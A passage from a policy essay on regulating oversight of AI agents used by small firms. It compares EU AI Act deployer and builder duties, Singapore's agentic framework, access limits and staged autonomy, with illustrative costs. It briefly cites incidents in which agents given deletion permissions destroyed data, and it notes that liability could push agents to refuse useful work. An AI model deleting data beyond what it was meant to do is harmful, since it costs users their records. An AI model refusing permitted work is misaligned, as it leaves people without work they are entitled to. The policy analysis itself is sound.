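| 26, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | Same dates |

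The current dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but did not reword them. The December 2027 date, 16 months later than planned, covers high-risk uses such as recruitment. The August 2028 date, a year later than planned, covers AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices.

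Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. It now requires them only to support the development of AI literacy, and it "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" in any individual. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms, and a strict duty would have been hard to define for a firm of fifteen people. But such a firm could now probably comply by circulating a short text like the one that did not significantly reduce Estonian pupils' acceptance of ChatGPT's wrong advice.

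The European Commission's *Article 26* is more demanding. It requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, they must stop using it and tell the builder and the authorities. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that deployers often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show that the office manager is responsible, but not that she can recognise a wrong merge or is allowed to stop the agent.

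Article 14 requires the builder to make oversight possible, including by enabling the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since people who know about the bias still fall for it. Huang also objects that the article doesn't specify the level at which oversight must operate. A user could approve 47 steps, each reasonable, without seeing the outcome they add up to.

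### Agents outside the high-risk rules

Most of these duties would not apply to the hire firm's customer list. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act has no separate category for agents, so the ordinary rules for AI systems cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Apart from regulated products, the AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose falls within certain sensitive areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and justice and democratic processes. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while an agent that tidies a customer database, answers routine email or writes ordinary business software would not. The Act also exempts people who use AI for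 purely personal, non-professional purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The three confirmed incidents, at SaaStr, at PocketOS and in Summer Yue's inbox, would therefore probably have fallen outside the high-risk rules. The list sorts systems by the area they are used in, but these agents were dangerous because they had permission to delete things.

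The AI Act's high-risk category may be wider than it looks. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product would be high-risk if its builder presented it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses. Many general office agents could therefore count as high-risk. But the May draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

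A deployer can also cross the boundary by accident. Suppose the builder clearly rules out using its agent for recruitment, but the hire firm's owner uses it to rank applicants for a driving job. By changing the agent's purpose, the firm may take on the builder's legal duties. The builder would normally have to tell the firm about known limitations and failures. Under the 2026 amendments, however, it owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, so the firm could have to meet the builder's duties without knowing what the builder knows about the agent.

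Agents already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect get further relief. The rules will cover such a system only if its design later changes significantly, which is hard to judge for a product that changes every few weeks. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

### A framework written for agents

Singapore took a different approach in January 2026 with its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly. The government updated the framework in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

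Singapore's framework would help the hire firm more than the EU's high-risk rules would, because it applies to any organisation that deploys agents, including those that buy them, and starts by limiting what the agent can do. But Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An owner who thinks a written rule makes deletion impossible has little reason to look for voluntary guidance.

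Huang credits the framework with calling for limited permissions, testing and continuous monitoring. But Huang thinks that, like Article 14, it depends largely on identifying risky actions beforehand, so it may miss harm that builds up through a series of permitted actions.

### The case for competent deployers

Some of the oversight has to happen with the deployer, because only the deployer knows its own data, customers and risks. The office manager of a marquee hire firm, unlike the agent's builder, knows that the two J. Smiths at one address are father and son, that a customer with no recent bookings hires the largest marquee every fifth summer, and that losing one school's delivery notes would ruin a Saturday in June. Article 26 reflects this by making deployers responsible for the relevance of the input data they control.

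Deployers also decide how much access to give an agent, and they get most of the benefit. It seems fair to expect an owner who gives an agent access to the firm's accounts to learn what that involves. Some of what the owner learns would apply to other agents.

However, a deployer who knows the customers may still not know how an agent will handle their records. The office manager can tell two customers apart, but this helps only if the agent shows her the pair. Research on training gives some support to practice with real failures and very little to short explanations, so a policy that pays for short explanations would make firms look competent without improving oversight much.

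Some recommendations for deployers also assume a larger organisation. Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to teach staff the signs of fatigue, rotate overseers to protect their attention, and preserve the skills the agent might replace. The hire firm has only one person who knows the customers well, so it can't rotate her.

### The case for safer products

A builder can make one change that applies to all its customers. It sees failures across thousands of them, chooses the defaults and designs the approval prompts, while each owner sees a handful of failures and controls only the settings the builder offers. This is a reason not to make oversight depend on owners understanding how an agent works, just as car passengers aren't expected to learn how an airbag decides when to inflate.

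Passi and Singh argue that users should not be responsible for supervising systems that nobody designed to be supervised. They ask builders to let users click on any part of a result to see the steps that produced it. They also ask for simple controls, with an explanation of what each one changes.

Their recommendations to deployers would also put pressure on builders. Before adopting an agent, a deployer should secure access to its logs, a right to independent assessment and clear rules on how long the builder keeps records. It should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, including cases where the agent used a tool without authority or reached its answer by an unsound method. Individuals, teams and the organisation as a whole should each have a distinct role in oversight.

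A hospital could negotiate terms like these. The hire firm pays a monthly subscription and has to accept the standard contract, so it would need a regulator, a trade association or a large customer to obtain them for it. Builders also disclose little about their safety testing, so it is hard for small buyers to reward careful builders.

The main objection to relying on builders instead is that a builder can't make every action safe without knowing the firm that uses the agent. It can prevent permanent deletion and make merges reversible, but it can't know which merges are right. A builder that is liable for every mistake might make its agent refuse useful work, or ask for approval so often that the overseer tires again. The case for relying on builders is therefore strongest for damage they can prevent or reverse without knowing anything about the firm.

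### The case for limits

A firm that deploys an agent has chosen to risk its own files, but its customers and job applicants usually haven't agreed to any risk and may never learn that an agent handled their information. People generally need more than good intentions to be allowed to fly airliners or prescribe medicine, and those who support limits see no reason to treat a powerful agent differently. They can also point out that nobody has yet shown that brief training or a better interface makes an unskilled overseer reliable.

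*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The paper says a builder should begin by listing everything the agent does to the outside world: its actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The hire firm could make a short version of that list before connecting anything, and might notice that "clean up the customer list" also gives the agent access to email.

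A broad ban on deployers with little expertise would take useful tools away from small firms, while larger competitors could afford qualified staff. Some employees would also go on using agents without telling anyone. Limits based on access would do much less harm. An unqualified deployer could freely use an agent to read records and suggest changes, but would need qualified oversight before the agent could delete anything permanently, make payments or make important decisions about people. This rule would have covered the confirmed incidents better than a list of sensitive areas, but it would still miss a read-only agent that gives bad advice.

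### Earned autonomy

Permission can be granted in stages. Airline pilots who have just qualified on a type of aircraft first fly passengers under supervision. The captain flying Asiana flight 214 was still in that stage when it crashed, with an instructor in the other pilot's seat, so supervision reduces risk without removing it.

A similar licence for overseers would cover one agent product and require them to show that they can catch its typical failures. It would be hard to maintain because an agent can change within weeks, while an aircraft type stays much the same for years. Licensing also gives builders a reason to play down changes, as Boeing did when it tried to avoid simulator training for the 737 MAX.

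An AI system could also earn autonomy in stages. For example, a state could let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The AI could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

These stages include too few patients to reliably reveal a rare mistake. Suppose the AI gives one patient in 200 a wrong prescription, and the physician recognises every mistake. The chance that the first 100 patients include no mistake is 0.995^100, or about 61%. For all 500 patients it is about 8%. If the physician recognises only half of the mistakes, the chance of finding none among the 500 rises to about 29%. The short list of treatments may therefore protect patients as much as the stages do, because it limits how much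 harm an unnoticed mistake can cause.

The hire firm could copy parts of this scheme. The office manager would approve the first 100 merges one at a time and review later ones afterwards, with both original records kept so that she could undo them. Like the physician, she could do the work herself. But the firm has only about 300 duplicates, so the job would end before the agent was given much freedom. A builder could pool results from many firms, though their customer lists would differ. The builder would also need a rule for restarting the count after an update, because 500 good decisions by the old model are weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

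### What it would cost, and what would settle it

Some invented prices illustrate how the costs compare. Suppose a round of training takes 12 hours of staff time at €25 an hour, or €300. A firm that repeats it four times a year to keep up with updates would pay €1,200. Suppose a builder spends €500,000 on making every merge reversible. Spread over 10,000 small customers, that is €50 each. With more than about 420 customers, the cost per customer would be lower than that of a year of training. An outside expert who visits one day a month, at €600 a visit, would cost the firm €7,200 a year.

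The €50 for reversible merges lets the firm undo a mistake once somebody notices it, while the €1,200 for training helps somebody notice it. The comparison still suggests that small firms should not spend their limited hours guarding against damage that a builder could prevent for everybody. On present evidence, protection against permanent loss should not depend on an untrained deployer, but the deployer will still have to judge whether two records describe the same customer, unless the firm gives up merging records.

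To test that division, researchers could recruit several hundred small organisations and give each an agent working on a copy of its own records. Half would get an ordinary product, and the other half one with restricted permissions and reversible changes. Within each half, some staff would practise on planted failures and others would receive only the standard instructions. After three months, the researchers would measure lasting damage, mistakes caught, and useful work completed.

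If untrained staff with the safer product suffered no more lasting damage than trained staff, the case for making builders responsible would be much stronger. If training prevented many losses with either product, public money for training would be easier to justify. If trained people using the safer product still failed to prevent serious harm to customers, limits on deployment would look necessary. The trial would also have to record who chose the permissions and who had the authority to stop the agent, because otherwise the results would show only who gave the final approval.
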